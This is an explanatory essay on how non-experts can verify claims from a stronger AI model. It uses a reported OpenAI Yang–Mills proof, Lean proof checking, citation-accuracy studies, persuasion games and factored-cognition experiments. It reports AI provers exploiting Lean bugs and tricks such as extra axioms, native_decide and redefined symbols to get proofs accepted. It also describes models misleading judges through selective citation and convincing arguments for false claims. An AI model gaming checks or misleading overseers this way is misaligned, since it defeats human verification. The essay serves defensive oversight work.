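Five physicists had to make this comparison for one of the most important results of 2026, which concerned Yang–Mills theory. The theory underlies the Standard Model of particle physics, and physicists have calculated with it successfully for decades, but nobody had shown that its quantum version exists as a consistent mathematical object in four dimensions. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof that it does and that it has a "mass gap", a minimum energy for any excitation above the vacuum.

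On 26 October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved existence. It claimed the same for quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks and gluons, and for a theory that completes the Standard Model. According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), OpenAI assigned a group of outside experts, called "shepherds", to each of its main announcements that day. It asked them to verify the proof, write an account that people could follow, check which earlier work the proof used and decide how to publish the material.

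The Yang–Mills shepherds were Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Gross, a Nobel laureate, chaired the group. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* describes the group's purpose as interpreting the AI result. Jaffe had co-written the Clay Institute's official description of the problem, so the group was very well placed to recognise the intended theorem. It had not requested or expected the submission, and decided to check the material before distributing it.

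OpenAI had given the group a Lean proof and a much longer written treatment, which runs to 1,147 pages according to Lausson (2026), *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*. According to Antipov (2026), *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик*, the proof divides spacetime into a grid of tiny cells, describes the fields on it, and then shrinks the cells towards zero. Earlier attempts had run into trouble at this last step.

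In one of the committee's progress statements, dated 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*) said they were checking that the definitions and problem statements in the Lean proof matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and that the Lean version agreed with the written treatment. They did not list reading the proof line by line to see whether it was valid, since the kernel had already checked that.

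The definitions needed this attention because "quantum field theory" has no single formal meaning that covers every case. The blog post *Formalization of QFT?* argues that an earlier Lean project's definition fits only the simplest kind of field and leaves out gauge theories such as Yang–Mills.

Lausson (2026) reports in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* that on 9 November the committee announced it would publish the Lean code. The committee accepted that the model had constructed pure Yang–Mills theory, meaning the force fields without any matter. Antipov adds that it had examined the code's dependencies and checked whether the code ran. The result does not settle whether the theory has a mass gap, or show that it has a unique limit as the volume of space becomes infinite. The committee did not assess OpenAI's claims about quantum chromodynamics.

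The argument was so long that the committee's members used Astra, an OpenAI model, to study the code. They accepted the proof but acknowledged that they still did not fully understand it. This matters little for the proof's validity. It matters more if they relied on Astra to understand the definitions, because a model from the same company could share the prover's mistakes about what the definitions mean.

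Douglas and colleagues wrote that the hard question in a case like this is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". According to the statement of 25 November, the first formal theorem, which OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim, was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory the model had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee therefore formulated stronger tests of its own, and the submission passed them. The statement does not set out what those tests required.

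An existence theorem is too weak if the wrong object can satisfy it. For example, a model could prove that "there is a list of 214 exams and a timetable that fits them into 20 sessions without a clash". The theorem is true, but the list could be one in which no two exams share a candidate. To settle the district's case, the theorem has to be about the district's own enrolment list. Similarly, proving that a quantum theory with certain properties exists does not prove that Yang–Mills theory exists if another theory could have those properties.

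The construction was good here and only the test was weak, so anyone who trusted the Lean label would have reached the right verdict. But they would have reached the same verdict about a different theory that met the weak test. Finding the gap required people who knew the subject well enough to say what the theorem should have been, and their first assessment took about two weeks.

The committee also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work on which the construction rests, which is something no kernel checks. Some mathematicians had criticised the committee for keeping the proof private in the meantime. The committee replied that a short, fixed delay is worthwhile because it lets a group publish a result together with an account of what the result establishes. But it accepted that the physics community should set such a policy, and it released all the remaining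 material the same day. It marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems it already knew of.

### Running the check and looking for hidden assumptions

Buzzard next asks whether the code compiles, which means that Lean can process all of it without an error. In an online discussion recorded by Buzzard and Kontorovich (2026), he recalls that someone claimed an advance on the Navier–Stokes problem, unrelated to OpenAI's later solution, and posted Lean code that did not compile. Buzzard rejected the claim on the first day for that reason.

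Compiling a large proof can take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Buzzard to look at 13 million lines of code. He ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because AI-generated code could in principle delete the files on a computer. The computer soon ran out of memory, and Buzzard declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled. An official with a laptop and one afternoon would have to rely on someone else to compile a proof that large. Whoever does it should have no stake in the answer, and preferably more than one person should do it.

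Lean code that compiles may still assume what it should prove. An author can declare any statement as an axiom and cite it in later proofs. A model could declare "the exams do not fit into 18 sessions" as an axiom and derive the theorem in one line, and the kernel would accept the proof because the conclusion does follow from the axiom. Similarly, the placeholder `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. Lean normally gives a warning, but later theorems can still rely on the unproved statement.

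The command `#print axioms` lists everything a theorem assumes. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, which noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* names as `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. An official only needs to check whether the list contains anything else, and she can do that without understanding these three.

One extra entry can come from `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a question by running a compiled program. This is much faster than having the kernel follow each step, and a model might well use it for millions of timetable cases. But the judge has to trust Lean's whole compiler as well as the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that bugs in compiled code have produced "proofs" of false statements, and they advise benchmark designers to forbid the tactic or restrict it carefully.

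Code can also interfere with what Lean does before the kernel checks the proof. *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* points out that people writing Lean code can modify almost any part of the process that turns source code into a proof term. For example, a file can redefine a familiar symbol so that a person reads it as "at most" but Lean interprets it as a different relation. The kernel then receives a valid proof of a statement other than the intended one.

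Models have already exploited bugs in Lean's software, whether or not they did so intentionally. Before version 4.20.0, Lean's `apply?` tactic could report success even though no finished theorem had passed the kernel. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to prove theorems in Lean, depended on this bug. Training rewards a prover for getting proofs accepted, so it will tend to reinforce any trick that achieves this. A bug that human users would rarely meet by accident is therefore a much greater risk when an AI model writes the proofs.

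### Errors in the kernel itself

None of this helps if the kernel is wrong. In 2026 Lean's developers dealt with a soundness bug in the kernel, a fault that can let a checker accept a proof of something false, and published a postmortem dated 1 August. Such a bug can be serious because every statement follows from a contradiction, so a model that could get the kernel to accept one contradiction could "prove" any claim.

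Buzzard accepts neither of two opposite views about papers that come with Lean code. Some people hold that such a paper is certainly correct. Others say that passing Lean's check means little, because Lean has had a soundness bug, probably has more, and is being used by AI models that exploit loopholes.

The second reaction seems too strong, because a kernel bug affects only proofs that trigger it. After a repair, anyone can run old proofs through the corrected kernel, which takes far less work than refereeing thousands of papers again. A judge can also check a proof with a second kernel that other programmers wrote, such as nanoda or Lean4Lean. A mistake is less likely to be in both kernels than in one, although both could inherit an error from the rules they implement.

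Comparator, a tool from the Lean community, combines several of these defences. A review with it works as follows:

1. Someone on the judge's side writes a challenge file that contains the definitions and the formal statement but no proof.
2. The model submits a solution file.
3. Comparator compiles the files in a sandbox and extracts the proof terms.
4. It confirms that the theorem in the solution is the one in the challenge, including the definitions on which the statement depends.
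5. It rejects any axiom that is not on an approved list, which also excludes `native_decide`.
6. It runs the extracted proof through a kernel again.

Another tool, SafeVerify, similarly compares a compiled submission with a compiled reference file. Either tool should reject a solution that redefines a symbol or adds an extra axiom. Ammanamanchi and colleagues consider Comparator an important step but still recommend using patched versions of Lean and inspecting the axioms.

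Neither tool checks whether the challenge states the right theorem. OpenAI's Lean file for the paper on Lech's conjecture, which is in a folder of Comparator challenges, states Corollary 5.4. The protection depends on who writes the challenge. If the model writes both the challenge and the proof, Comparator shows only that the model proved its own statement. The official should have the statement written and reviewed before she sees a proof.

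### Which disputes fit this form

The exam question suits a machine-checked proof because the claim "No clash-free timetable with 18 sessions exists" involves only a list of exams, a list of overlapping pairs and a range of numbers. A Lean user could write the statement in a few lines, and the official could follow a plain-language version of it. She could compare the two lists with the board's records and test the definition of a clash on last year's timetable. Lean would check the proof, so a claim of absence that had looked only partly checkable would become fully checkable.

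A formal proof can also settle a conflict between experts. Quanta Magazine reports on a proof by Levent Alpöge that a certain mathematical object exists, although an influential 1996 paper had said it could not. Boris Alexeev of OpenAI formally proved a version of the statement. The mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid says this is making people confident that the statement is correct, though they have only begun to understand Alpöge's proof and how it relates to the formal one. Mathematicians now think the 1996 paper is wrong.

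Disputes about definitions are harder to settle. In 2012 the mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki published a long argument that he says proves the abc conjecture, but many mathematicians reject one step, Corollary 3.12. Mochizuki (2026) plans to put the argument into Lean, beginning with the derivation of that corollary from the theorem before it, but describes the code so far as skeletal. A complete Lean proof of the abc conjecture would end the dispute, because the conjecture's statement is short enough for anyone in the field to check. A Lean proof of the disputed step alone might not end it, because critics could reply that the formal version of the preceding theorem assumes more than Mochizuki has proved.

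Machine-checked proofs suit software to the extent that people can write down what it should do. A specification is a formal statement of a program's required behaviour, and a proof can show that the program meets it for every input. But specifications can go wrong in the same ways as the statements of theorems. If a specification requires only that a sorting program return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

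Experienced teams have this trouble too. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, proved that their code meets its specification, but according to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the developers had to revise the specification many times to make it match the behaviour they wanted.

The exam board could therefore replace "the marking software has no bugs" with requirements that the official can read. One might be that a candidate's total equals the sum of the marks for each question, and another that a higher mark on one question never lowers the grade. A proof could establish both for every possible script, but it would cover only the program, so it could not show that the scanner reads handwriting correctly. It also would not reveal that the board had forgotten a requirement.

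Lean can check little in other disputes. A model could prove that a timetable minimises a formula for stress, but Lean cannot check whether the formula reflects what candidates feel. It also cannot check whether a forecast of next year's enrolment is right, or whether a cited document supports the use a model makes of it.

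## Checking citations and other evidence as a non-expert

A clash-free timetable proves that ten days are enough. Suppose the district objects that ten days will give many candidates two exams on the same day, which will lower their marks. No proof can settle this, because it depends on how candidates perform. The stronger model replies that a second exam on the same day does not lower marks, and it cites a study of 4,100 university students. The official has never read a paper on exam performance, but she has a library account and an afternoon to check the study.

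### Four tests for a citation

The citation should change her mind only as far as it passes four tests, which become harder for a layperson from top to bottom.

| Test | What the official does | Can a layperson do it? |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Looks it up by title in a library catalogue, without using the model's link | Yes, in a minute or two |
| It says what the model attributes to it | Finds the passage and compares the wording and figures | Usually, if the full text is available |
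| It supports the claim | Compares the people, conditions and certainty in the claim with those in the source | Partly: plain mismatches yes, flaws in method rarely |
| It represents the evidence as a whole | Looks for other studies and weighs them | Rarely |

In the exam case, the official finds the study in the catalogue under the title, authors and year that the model gave. She then looks up the result and sees that the model reported it correctly. Students averaged 0.4 marks out of 100 less in the second exam of a day, with a margin of error of 1.2 marks, and the researchers call the difference insignificant.

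The study's support for the model's claim is weaker. The result is compatible with a loss of up to 1.6 marks, so it suggests that any average loss is small but does not rule one out. The students were also adults sitting two-hour papers, while the district's candidates are 16 and sit three-hour papers. The official can notice both mismatches without training, but she probably cannot tell whether the researchers allowed for the possibility that stronger students choose heavier timetables.

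She has almost no way of knowing about the rest of the evidence. Suppose there are six later studies, and the four that tested school pupils found losses of three to five marks. Neither the model's answer nor the cited study mentions them, and a search for "two exams in one day" could miss all six if researchers call the subject "assessment spacing". The claim would then probably be false for these candidates, even though the citation is genuine and accurate.

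Real citations fail in similar ways. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) describes a model that put a COVID-19 vaccine's efficacy at about 91% and cited a real article, but the article was an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The figure was roughly right, and the model had named the correct trial in its text. A bad citation is therefore a reason to ask for a better one, but only weak evidence that the claim is false.

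Some mismatches are harder to see. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* (Ekenci and Altan, 2026) reports that ChatGPT compared radiotherapy with surveillance but cited a study that compared two doses of radiotherapy. A patient who checked only that the study was about radiotherapy would have missed the mismatch. *When fluency outpaces provenance* notes that people checking health claims may lack time, knowledge of the subject, access to databases or fluency in the language.

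### How often citations support their claims

In 2022, DeepMind's GopherCite backed its answers with quotations that its software copied word for word from web pages, so every quotation was real. Human raters found its answers plausible and supported by the quotation 80% of the time on one set of factual questions. Its developers warned that a claim can have supporting evidence and still be false. In 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang audited four generative search engines, which write an answer from search results and add citations. About three quarters of the citations supported their sentence, but only about half of the sentences had full support from their citations.

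Early chatbots also invented sources. *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests* could confirm the existence of only 60 of 162 references from a GPT-4 chat tool. Tools that search as they write have largely solved this problem. Jeong audited 4,863 citations from three AI models answering biomedical questions and found that only 0.7% did not lead to a real paper. But when another model checked the claims against the titles and abstracts of the real papers, it judged that 15.9% of the citations did not support the claim at all and another 46.7% supported it only partly. A judge model from a different company rated 10.6% as unsupported.

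General research tools do worse by some measures. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For the leading companies' models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. The share of supported claims fell as models searched more. GPT-5.4's citations supported 79% of its claims when it could make two tool calls, such as searches, and 17% when it could make 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%.

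These figures probably overstate the problem. The software treats a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it, though it may not be meant for all of them. The decline is still a reason not to treat a long list of references as a sign of careful work.

Medical answers offer the best recent evidence, because doctors did some of the checking. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 800 questions and found that 50–90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's individual statements were unsupported. Doctors who independently assessed the answers reached similar results.

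Ekenci and Altan, both urologists, checked ChatGPT's answers to 61 questions in August 2026. None of the 228 sources it gave were invented, and 86.4% fully supported the claims, 11% partly supported them and 2.6% did not support them. In December 2024, 80.1% had given full support. That increase was too small to rule out chance, even though the share of reputable sources had risen from 77.4% to 96.9%. A respected publisher's name is therefore a poor substitute for reading the cited passage. If failures are independent, all the sources in an answer that cites four will fully support its claims only about 56% of the time (0.864⁴).

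Other measurements of citation accuracy vary widely. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found accuracy of 40–80% across AI search and research tools. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which accuracy was 78% for OpenAI's research tool and 94% for Claude with search.

Much of this spread may come from the checkers. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five automated checkers on the same AI-written answers, and the share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. On 208 examples that people had labelled, the most lenient checker accepted 90% of the supported claims but flagged only 54% of the unsupported ones. The strictest flagged 97% of the unsupported claims but accepted only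 25% of the supported ones. Most of the difference in rates came from strict checkers rejecting good citations. A published error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which checker was used and what rule it applied.

### What twenty minutes of research achieved

An official could ignore the model's citations and research the question herself. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works for non-experts. After reanalysing an earlier experiment, they suspected that people in such studies often answer the questions they know and defer to the model on the rest, so they chose questions that few participants could answer alone.

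The 106 participants were freelancers in the United Kingdom. Over several weeks, each received 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into or out of Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers. For each one, a participant:

1. gave an initial probability for each answer;
2. read the answer and argument of GPT-4, knowing that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time";
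3. gave a revised probability;
4. researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using generative AI;
5. gave a final probability.

GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Half the participants also saw six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), gives examples such as asking for the exact translation of the Lojban word "klaku". Someone could look up every word this way and still miss an error in how the words combine.

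Participants with the research questions ended up right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, a difference that chance could explain. Neither group did better than the 75% they would have scored by always deferring to GPT-4, even though each person did 16 hours of research (48 questions at 20 minutes each).

Participants' average confidence in GPT-4's answers also rose after they did the research that was supposed to expose its errors, even on questions where GPT-4 was wrong. It rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so participants were somewhat sensitive to the difference.

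Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. Participants expected GPT-4 to be right. When they found support for any of its statements, they may have become more confident in its final answer, although a wrong answer can rest on many true statements. A legal argument, for instance, can describe several real exceptions to a rule and then apply one that does not fit the case. Participants also took it as support when they found nothing that contradicted the model. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed" the model's answer and concluded that the AI must be correct.

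Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, but how strong it is depends on how likely the search was to find an error if there was one. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and 20 minutes of research would expose 20% of its wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the answer is right rises only from 75% to 79% (0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8)). If the research would expose 80% of wrong answers, it rises to 94%.

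This calculation also shows why the result points to a bias and not just bad luck. Of 100 wrong answers, a careful researcher in the first case would reject 20 and become slightly more confident in the other 80. Her average confidence in the wrong answers would fall from 75% to about 63%, whereas the participants' average rose. But the web pages they found may also have misled them, and GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 questions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the rise came from each cause. It also had no comparison group that researched the questions without first seeing GPT-4's answer.

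Poor research questions probably contributed. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among those it had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested only two simple arrangements with lay judges, and that the result might differ with experts or easier questions.

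### Explanations, passages and both sides

Whether people catch a model's mistakes also depends on what the model shows them. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge claims that others had written to be hard to verify, such as one about how many spacecraft have visited Neptune. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true. Some saw only the claim, and others also saw ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation ChatGPT had written from those passages, or both. A fifth group saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing for the claim and one against it.

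People with the passages were right 73% of the time and people with the single explanation 74%, compared with 59% for people with neither. Reading the explanation took about one minute per claim, and reading the passages took two and a half. These averages don't show how different the results were when ChatGPT was wrong.

| What people saw | Right when ChatGPT's single explanation was right | Right when it was wrong |
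|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People were less accurate with a wrong explanation than with no help. Adding the passages did not clearly fix this, even though people spent time reading them. People who read ChatGPT's explanations did slightly worse than they would have by copying its verdicts, which were right 78% of the time.

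Showing both sides raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims ChatGPT got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on the ones it got right. If these rates held for other models, showing both sides would improve overall accuracy only when the single explanation was wrong more than 40% of the time (14 / (14 + 21)). For a model that is right 95% of the time, overall accuracy would fall by about 12 points. Showing both sides could still be worthwhile if false acceptances do far more harm than false rejections.

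People lost accuracy partly because ChatGPT could argue convincingly for a falsehood. One claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins. The explanation for it repeated "third" as if it came from Wikipedia, while the explanation against it gave the correct rank, fifth. A reader could settle this by checking the Wikipedia passage, but people who saw both explanations did not have the passages. Many chose whichever explanation seemed stronger.

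Each group had only 16 people, and the experiment used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, a model that is long out of date. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they may also produce more convincing arguments for them. The original text was the safest material in the experiment for checking claims like these.

### Why an interested party might reveal everything

Seeing the original text does not help a judge if the model shows only the passages that favour its answer. Economists have studied this problem in persuasion games, in which an interested party can hold back facts but cannot fake them. Under the right conditions, the judge still learns the facts that the party holds back.

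Suppose a supplier wants to sell the exam board some marking software. A laboratory has graded the software from 1 to 5, with each grade equally likely, and issued a certificate that the supplier can show or hide but cannot forge. The board pays more the higher it expects the grade to be.

1. If every supplier hid its certificate, the board would expect the average grade, which is 3. Suppliers with a 4 or 5 would earn more by showing theirs.
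2. Once they do, only suppliers with a 1, 2 or 3 remain silent, so the board expects a 2 from a silent supplier. A supplier with a 3 now gains by showing its certificate.
3. Silence then means a 1 or a 2, and the board expects 1.5. A supplier with a 2 shows its certificate.
4. Only suppliers with a 1 are left, so the board treats silence as proof of the lowest grade.

Economists call this unravelling. The board learns every grade, even though each supplier cares only about the price. This works because the board knows what the certificate measures, and knows that every supplier has one and wants to look good.

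*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines the common view that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. It finds that competition may be unnecessary if the judge reasons strategically and is well informed about the relevant facts and the parties' preferences. If the judge is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is generally not enough. An opponent who supplies missing evidence may therefore help such a judge without fully making up for what she doesn't know.

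### Why it fails when the judge does not know what exists

Now suppose the laboratory has graded only 500 of 1,000 suppliers, and a supplier without a certificate cannot prove that it has none. The 500 ungraded suppliers have an average quality of 3 and have to stay silent. If the 100 suppliers graded 1 and the 100 graded 2 also stay silent, the board expects a quality of about 2.6 from a silent supplier ((500 × 3 + 100 × 1 + 100 × 2) / 700). That is better than a 1 or a 2, so those suppliers keep hiding their certificates. A supplier graded 3 still prefers to show its certificate, so the unravelling stops there.

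The official with the study of university students is worse off than the board. The board knows that some suppliers have certificates, but she does not know that anyone has tested school pupils, so she cannot notice that such a test is missing or draw any conclusion from its omission. *Strategic Argumentation* gives the example of a patient who does not know which factors matter when choosing a treatment and relies on a doctor who may profit from one of the options. The doctor can mislead this patient without lying.

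A model can also mislead people with accurate citations. Suppose taking two exams in one day had no effect on marks, and 40 studies tested for an effect at the usual 5% significance threshold. About two of them would report an effect by chance. A model could cite only those two and quote both correctly.

The official also may not know how the model is biased. She can expect a supplier to want a higher price, but a model's training may have taught it to agree with the user, sound certain or stop searching early. If the model omits a study, it may have hidden the study, ignored it or never found it. She cannot tell which, and the omission affects her ruling the same way in each case.

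AI research tools often give only one side of a debate. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked several of these tools leading questions on debated topics, and counted an answer as one-sided unless it included at least one statement for and one against. Even by this lenient standard, 54.7% of answers from GPT-5's research mode and 94.8% of those from Copilot were one-sided. The official should therefore ask the model how a second exam on the same day affects marks, rather than ask it to confirm that a second exam does no harm.

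### What to ask the model for

For each claim that matters to the ruling, the official should ask for the exact passage cited for it, with the surrounding paragraph and its location in the source. She should read the passage before reading the model's account of it. A few passages matched to specific claims are more useful than 40 references at the end of a report, because she can check every passage in an afternoon.

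She should also ask for the strongest source against the claim, along with the relevant passage. This differs from asking the model to argue both sides, which led ChatGPT to invent support for a falsehood in Si and colleagues' experiment. The model should be allowed to answer that it found none. In the exam case, a model that had found the studies of school pupils would have to show her one or make a false statement that she could later discover.

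The most useful addition is a record of which databases the model searched, what search terms it used, what came up, what it opened and why it left out the rest. The search software should produce the list of searches and results, because a model could describe searches it never made. If the list has seven studies and the model cites one, the official can ask about the other six. Because she knows they exist, she can again draw conclusions from what the model leaves out, as she could with the supplier. She can also rerun a search, or ask a librarian whether the search terms were sensible. The record still won't show her any study that the searches missed.

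Good records make claims easier to check. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) compares Xcientist, an AI research system built to link its claims to evidence, with other systems. An audit with a fixed budget could not verify 7.2% of Xcientist's records, compared with 41.8–58.6% for the others. When GPT-6 Astra reassessed the other systems' 172 unresolved records with web access, it found support for 113 (about two thirds), classified 34 as having drifted from the evidence, and left 25 unresolved. So an official who rejects every claim she cannot trace will reject many true ones if the records are poor.

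If a non-expert has too many citations to read, an automated checker can help her choose which to check. *GANDR* (2026) tested one against the judgments of two people with legal training, who labelled 148 statements from AI-written legal answers without seeing the checker's verdicts. The checker flagged 87.5% of the statements they questioned, and 80% of its warnings were right. It can miss a claim when it splits an answer into statements, and it has trouble with claims that something does not exist, since there may be no source to cite.

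Goo and colleagues show how to set such a checker so that it catches a chosen share of unsupported citations. People first label a set of citations by hand, and the checker scores each one on how well the source supports the claim. Suppose 99 of them are unsupported and the official wants to catch at least 90% of future unsupported citations. She has the checker flag every citation that scores at or below the 90th-lowest of those 99 scores. A new unsupported citation is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99, so the checker will flag it at least 90% of the time.

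That guarantee holds only if the new citations resemble the labelled ones, so a threshold from biomedical papers may not work for studies of exams. It also doesn't limit how many good citations the checker flags, and the official still has to read those passages herself. It doesn't cover studies the model never cited, either.

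## Splitting an argument into steps and checking a sample

Even if every citation the stronger model gives the official is genuine and accurate, she still has to rule on the argument built on them. For example, the model might send her 40 pages of reasoning in 50 steps to show that the board can run a ten-day season with its present staff, and she couldn't follow all of it in an afternoon. She could divide the argument among several people who each judge one small part, or check a few parts chosen at random.

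### A tree of smaller claims

Factored cognition is the idea that people can settle a hard question by splitting it into pieces, each small enough for someone who sees nothing else. The argument becomes a tree. The claim under review sits at the top, smaller claims support it, and each of those rests on still smaller claims or on evidence that a judge can look at directly. The staffing claim might rest on three others:

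- No session needs more than 60 invigilators.
- At least 60 invigilators are available for every session.
- Invigilators who work twice in a day can get from one hall to the next in time.

One judge sees only the first claim and its evidence, which is the number of candidates in each hall and the board's rule on candidates per invigilator. Another judge sees all three claims without their evidence, assumes they are true, and decides whether the staffing claim follows. It doesn't, because someone could fall ill on a day when all 60 have to work, so this judge should object even though all three claims are true.

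Each task can stay the same size as the tree grows, so laypeople might together check an argument that none of them could follow as a whole. But the number of tasks grows quickly. If every claim splits into three for five levels, people have to make 364 judgments.

### Ought's experiment

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested this on claims about film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. The judges did not read the reviews. For each review:

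1. An expert read the whole text and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true, or at least 90% likely to be false.
2. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and those with quotations from the review.
3. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.
4. At least four judges per step, who did not see the other steps, estimated how likely the step's claim was to be true given the material in front of them.
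5. Ought accepted the top claim only if every step passed, so one weak step was enough for a rejection.

The analysis covers 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false. People who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two-level trees, which averaged about four steps, the method at its best settings accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. It therefore distinguished some good arguments from bad ones, but it rejected more than half of the true claims.

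Ought chose those settings after seeing the results, and the verdicts depended heavily on them because judges gave widely different estimates for the same step. Taking roughly the lowest estimate for each step and requiring it to exceed 29% gave 67% accuracy, while taking the middle estimate and requiring it to exceed 75% gave 55%, little better than chance. Someone applying the method to new claims would not know which settings to use.

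To find out what went wrong, Ought looked at individual trees under intermediate settings, where nine false claims were accepted and 12 true ones rejected. In eight of the nine false acceptances, judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One of these claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims established that the review discussed the film's politics and that the reviewer was excited to see the film spread. None showed that the reviewer was excited because of the politics, and the actual reason was the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point out the gap because rebuttals had to be quotations, and no quotation stated what was missing.

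Some evidence was also too spread out to fit into a small step. One false claim described a film's characters as high-school activists, and the quotations supporting it called them "kids" and "brats". The whole review makes it fairly clear that they are adults, but no short quotation does. Indirect or ambiguous evidence also contributed to six of the 12 false rejections. Ought expected larger trees to help, but its results do not show whether two levels worked better than one.

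### How small errors add up

If one failed step is enough to reject an argument, larger trees also make a judge more likely to reject a sound one. A judge who assesses 98% of steps correctly, with independent mistakes, will reject about 64% of sound 50-step arguments (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). To accept 95% of them, she would have to assess about 99.9% of steps correctly.

False acceptances are much rarer if she spots a faulty step as reliably as she recognises a sound one. When exactly one of the 50 steps is faulty, she accepts the argument only if she misses that step and passes the other 49, which happens 0.7% of the time (0.02 × 0.98⁴⁹). But if the model writes persuasively enough that she misses half of all faulty steps, she accepts 19% of these arguments. Her accuracy across all steps could still be close to 98%, because faulty steps are rare.

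Repeating each judgment reduces the effect of random errors. If three judges with 98% accuracy vote on every step, a sound 50-step argument passes about 94% of the time, but this requires 150 judgments. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applies the same principle to AI models. Its system, MAKER, samples a language model repeatedly at each small step until one answer leads by a set number of votes. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

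That calculation treats the samples as independent, but judgments from people who share a blind spot are not. Several of Ought's judges looked at every step and often overlooked the same missing evidence, so more votes could have confirmed the mistake. More votes also wouldn't help against an obfuscated argument, because even an honest expert cannot locate its faulty step.

### Drawing checks at random

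Zhang and colleagues ask how many passed checks justify accepting a claim if the judge checks only a sample. In their conference schedule example, the organiser first lists every requirement. Each session's speakers and room must be available at the scheduled time, and no two overlapping sessions may share a speaker or a room. In each round she draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records.

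Two numbers describe a check. The first, q, is an upper bound on the chance that a false claim passes when the organiser carries out the check correctly. If the list has 20 requirements and at least one fails, a random draw misses it at most 19 times in 20, so q is 0.95. The second, c, is a lower bound on the chance that she carries out the check correctly. Together they bound the chance that a false claim passes the check as she actually performs it:

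q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The formula allows for the worst case, in which a false claim passes every time she makes a mistake.

The organiser also chooses δ, the highest chance of a false acceptance that she will tolerate, and keeps a running evidence value, M:

1. M starts at 1.
2. Each passed check multiplies M by 1/q̄.
3. A failed check ends the review with a rejection.
4. She accepts the claim once M reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for a limit of 5%.
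5. If she runs out of rounds first, she rejects the claim.

### What the two guarantees say

For a false claim, the protocol guarantees that

P(accept) ≤ δ

whatever strategy the model uses. The proof treats M like the money of a gambler who cannot get better than fair odds. When the claim is false, M grows by a factor of 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise drops to zero, so on average it does not rise. A gambler who starts such a game with 1 reaches 20 at most one time in 20. This remains true if the model adapts its answers to the organiser's questions.

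For a true claim and an honest model, the guarantee is

P(accept) ≥ a₁c₁ × a₂c₂ × … × a_K c_K

Here K is the number of passes needed, and each a is a lower bound on the chance that the model supplies adequate material for that check. Only this second guarantee depends on the model being honest.

Reaching M = 20 does not make a claim 95% likely to be true. If a model submits 1,000 claims and only 10 are true, a 5% limit on accepting false claims still allows up to about 50 of them to pass, so most of the accepted claims could be false. To judge how likely an accepted claim is to be true, the organiser also needs a rough estimate of how often the model is right.

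### How many checks a 5% limit requires

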